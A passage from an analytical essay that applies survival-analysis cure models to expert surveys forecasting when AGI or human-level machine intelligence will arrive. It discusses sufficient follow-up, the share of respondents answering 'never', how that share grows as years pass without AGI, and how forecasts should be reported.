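Sy and Taylor also steady their estimates by assuming that anyone still well after the last observed relapse is cured. Applied to a forecast, this assumption would assign the whole residual to "never", which is 45% for the average HLMI answers. The gamma curves in the AI Impacts surveys instead assign all of it to late arrival. The answers don't imply either convention, but Sy and Taylor reserve theirs for studies that have continued well past most of the relapses.

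### How long is long enough?

Statisticians call this requirement "sufficient follow-up". Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, trace the term to Maller and Zhou, who defined it precisely in the early 1990s. Under their definition, the longest possible observation time must reach the latest time at which an uncured patient could relapse. If follow-up is shorter, a long flat stretch in the curve may only mean that the remaining relapses are slow.

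Read strictly, the condition can never hold for the curves used in AGI forecasts. A gamma or lognormal distribution has no latest possible arrival time, because it puts some probability after every date. Putter and Andersen raise this objection to cure models in general.

In practice, analysts tolerate a small remainder. One check, developed by Selukar and Othus and demonstrated by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, uses the fitted curve to calculate

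(1 − G(H)) / (1 − F(H)).

The numerator is the share of uncured patients who have not relapsed by the end of the study, and the denominator is the same share among all patients. The ratio should be below 0.05. In a leukaemia trial with 261 patients, the last event came after 4.6 years, observation continued until 7.3 years, and the ratio was 0.006. The next table applies this check to the AGI curves, although it was not designed for that use.

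| Fitted curve | End of observation or horizon | Still to come, if it ever comes | Not yet happened, in total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia trial | 7.3 years | 0.2% | 32% | 0.006 |
| Lifland, π = 0.915 | 59 years | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |
| LEAP, π = 0.85 | 74 years | 6% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Biological anchors, π = 0.84 | 80 years | 7% | 22% | 0.3 |
| HLMI, π = 0.81 | 40 years | 33% | 45% | 0.7 |

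All four forecasts fail by a wide margin. The HLMI curve would have passed only if the survey had asked about a date some 165 years away instead of 40.

Data can pass Maller and Zhou's tests and still produce a wrong estimate of the cured share. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of them cured, whose risk rose and fell in regular waves. When they stopped observation during a lull, the survival curves looked flat, the data passed the tests, and a cure model estimated that about 55% of patients were cured. When they extended observation to the next lull, the data passed again and the estimate fell to 25%. They acknowledge that the waves were artificial, but a field that advances in bursts with long lulls between them would have a hazard of roughly that shape.

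A hospital has to wait 20 years to learn whether patients relapse in year 20, but researchers can ask survey respondents today about AGI in 2200 or 2500, and can also ask directly for the probability that it never arrives. Respondents may give these questions very little thought, but at least the answers come from them instead of the formula.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, did ask directly about "never". In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers about when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be that system. Researchers who were shown fixed dates gave an average probability of 61% by 2100, which leaves 39%. The average probability of "never" was 29%, so "never" made up roughly three quarters of the remaining probability, and later centuries only about ten percentage points. The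 split is approximate because only some of the researchers gave a probability for 2100.

Applying the same proportion to LEAP's 20% residual gives a probability of about 15% that AGI never arrives. That is probably too high for AGI, because some people who expect machines to do any job still doubt that a machine could feel anything. But it is evidence against assuming, as a gamma curve does, that the whole residual is late arrival.

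Dreksler and colleagues gave other respondents fixed probabilities and asked them to name a year for each, with no way to answer "never". The researchers among them gave a median year of 2100 for a 90% chance, while researchers asked directly for the probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that leaving out "never" made the dates earlier and less reliable.

### One certain sceptic or ten mild doubters

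The researchers' average probability of "never" was 29%, but their median was 10%, so a minority must have given very high probabilities. An average curve doesn't show this, because it can level off at the same height whether a few people are sure of "never" or many people each have some doubt.

In the earlier invented panel of ten, nine members share an exponential curve with a median of 20 years, and the tenth is certain that AGI will never come. In a second panel, all ten members use the same curve multiplied by 0.9.

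| | Nine believers, one sceptic | Ten mild doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability by year 20 | 45% | 45% |
| Average probability by year 60 | 79% | 79% |
| Level the average approaches | 90% | 90% |
| 50% date of a typical member | 20 years | 23 years |
| "Never" answers for the 90% date | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Average never probability after 40 years without AGI | 10% | 31% |

The groups have the same average at every date, so analyzing the pooled curve could not distinguish them. Adding a "never" box at the 90% level would.

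The last row matters if the forecast is to stay in use. Forty years without AGI don't change the views of the nine believers or the sceptic on whether it is possible, because they all began certain, but each mild doubter becomes three times as doubtful. A plain average of the first group keeps the sceptic's weight at 10%. An analyst could make the first group behave like the second by giving more weight to members whose forecasts had done better, which would raise the sceptic's weight to 31%.

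In the AI Impacts data, full automation of labor looks more like the group with the sceptic, since Adamczewski found the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 bunched near 0% and 100%. He found no such strong split for HLMI. The band around the published curve can't show whether respondents are split in this way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, describes drawing its band by resampling respondents 10,000 times, which measures the precision of the average. With enough respondents, the band becomes narrow however much they disagree. Adamczewski notes that a band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire chart.

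### What waiting does to the never probability

Every year without AGI uses up some of the probability of arrival and leaves the probability of "never" untouched, so "never" becomes a larger share of what remains:

probability of never, given no AGI by time t = (1 − π) / (1 − F(t)).

The HLMI cure curve starts with a 19% probability that HLMI never arrives and gives about a 20% chance that it arrives within ten years. If it doesn't, the probability of never rises to 19% out of the remaining 80%, or about 23%. Davidson's model used the same arithmetic for the years since 1956. The next table compares the three HLMI curves, which agreed closely over the survey's 40 years.

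| Years without HLMI | Exponential | Defective Gompertz | Cure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 7% | 23% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 29% |
| 40 | 0% | 12% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 27% | 79% |

Ordinary distributions assign zero probability to "never". This is a serious objection to them, because a forecaster who starts at zero will still be at zero after a thousand years without AGI.

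The median also moves later as years pass without HLMI. On the cure curve it starts at 2057, and after ten years without HLMI it is about 2071. After 53 years, the probability of "never" would pass 50% and there would be no median. Cancer researchers sometimes use this calculation to decide when a patient counts as cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* cites a definition by Boussari and colleagues, under which a patient is cured once the probability of cure, given survival so far, reaches 95%. On the HLMI curve, the probability of "never" would reach 95% after about 160 years without HLMI.

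The formula uses only the fact that HLMI has not arrived. Suppose AI also made great progress during those ten years, and that such progress was four times as likely if HLMI is achievable as if it will never arrive. Dividing the odds of "never" by four then lowers its probability from 23% to 7%, well below what it was at the start of the ten years.

There has been plenty of evidence of AI progress. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. But such progress is mainly evidence against AGI being impossible, and it could make a permanent ban more likely if it alarms people.

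### Whether to include a never share

For near dates, an analyst can reasonably leave out the probability that AGI never arrives. A curve with two parameters is easier to fit and explain than one that includes this probability as a third, and the answers barely constrain it. It also makes little difference to a median only a few years away, such as Metaculus's or Lifland's.

The wording of a question can also justify leaving out the probability that AGI never arrives. Grace and colleagues' HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. Under that assumption, almost the only reason AGI would never arrive is that it is impossible, so a reader who is certain that AGI is possible can accept a curve that reaches 100%. Their question about full automation of labor didn't include the assumption, so the same justification doesn't apply to it.

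Putter and Andersen have a more basic objection to cure models, which describe an absence of events. They would rather ask what happens to the patient. For AGI, this would mean separate forecasts of a permanent ban, of a catastrophe, and of AGI if neither occurs. A policymaker would find these more useful than a single probability that AGI never arrives, which combines things governments can influence with things they can't. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking how timelines would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies, since a probability alone doesn't show what a decision would change.

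These are good reasons not to fit a never share, but they don't justify publishing a curve that reaches 100% in 2300. That curve sets the never share to zero, and usually nobody asked respondents whether they agreed with that. In the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents plainly disagreed, since they wrote "never" and the analysts recorded an arrival in a hundred million years.

The choice of formula matters most for late probabilities and distant medians, above all for full automation of labor. The formula with fewer parameters gives a median of 2145, but having fewer parameters doesn't make that median better supported.

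So it makes sense to use a never share when respondents have stated one, as two members of Samotsvety did. When they haven't, the analyst should end the curve at the last date in the question and not split the remaining probability between "later" and "never". A fitted π can still be used to test how much the late numbers depend on the formula, but nobody should quote it as the experts' opinion.

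### What to report

The most reliable number in any of these forecasts is the probability by a named year that respondents considered. A summary should give it first, along with any condition in the question. Adamczewski's shortest suggested summary of the 2023 survey gives only a range, 2048 to 2103, for when full automation is most likely to become feasible. It omits that a fifth of the probability lies after 2103, and that some of that fifth may be "never".

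The next item is the probability that AGI ever arrives, or a statement that the survey didn't ask for it. For a group, both the mean and the median are needed because they can differ widely, as they did among the researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed (29% and 10%). A survey can collect this probability by adding one question that asks people to divide 100% between "by 2100", "after 2100" and "never".

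The report should then give both the unconditional and the conditional median, and label each. If the published curve is unconditional and π, the probability that AGI ever arrives, is known, the conditional median is the date at which the curve reaches π/2. With π = 0.8, that is the 40% date, which often lies between two stated points and so requires no assumption about the tail. If π is unknown, only the unconditional median is available. If the stated probabilities stop short of 50%, the report should state that this median is extrapolated.

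For LEAP, this would read, "The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. Counting the chance that they don't, the probability passes 50% around 2057. The survey did not separate 'after 2100' from 'never'." The definition should appear once and in one form. The announcement's main text uses the 90th-percentile standard, but its footnote refers to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

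The entry for full automation of labor in the 2023 survey would be less tidy. It would list an average probability of 25% within 50 years, from the respondents who were given fixed years, and a published median of 2116, which rests partly on extrapolation. It would have no figure for the probability that full automation ever happens.
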